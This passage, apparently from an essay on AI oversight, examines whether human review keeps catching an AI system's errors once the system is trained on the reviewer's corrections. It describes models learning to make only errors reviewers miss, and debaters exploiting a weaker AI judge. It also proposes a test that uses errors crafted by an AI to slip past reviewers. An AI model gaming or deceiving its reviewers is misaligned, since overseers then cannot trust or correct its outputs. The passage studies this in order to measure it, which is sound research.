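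Suppose the machine errs in 10% of cases and its reviewer corrects 60% of those errors. Its developers train it on her corrections until it stops making the kinds of error she catches. Its error rate falls to 4%, but she now misses all the remaining errors, and in every 100 cases she changes 4.8 right answers to wrong ones. Anyone who assumed she still caught 60% of its errors would think she was correcting 2.4 cases in every 100.

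This has begun to happen in experiments. Carro and colleagues cite research in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite more hopeful work by Kenton and colleagues, in which training by debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method. The objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a constant catch rate, especially for systems trained on human approval. It matters less for formal proofs, because flattery has no effect on a proof checker.

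Researchers could test the procedure by choosing, say, fifty review tasks and having several people independently answer the five questions for each. They would publish the year they expected review to stop helping, before anyone had measured it. Every year after that, they would plant errors in each task, leave a random sample of cases unreviewed for comparison, and count how many errors reviewers corrected and how many right answers they spoiled. Some of the planted errors should come from an AI system trained to get them past reviewers, because randomly chosen errors would not test the objection. The five questions are worth asking only if the forecasts beat the much simpler rule that review which helps this year will help next year.
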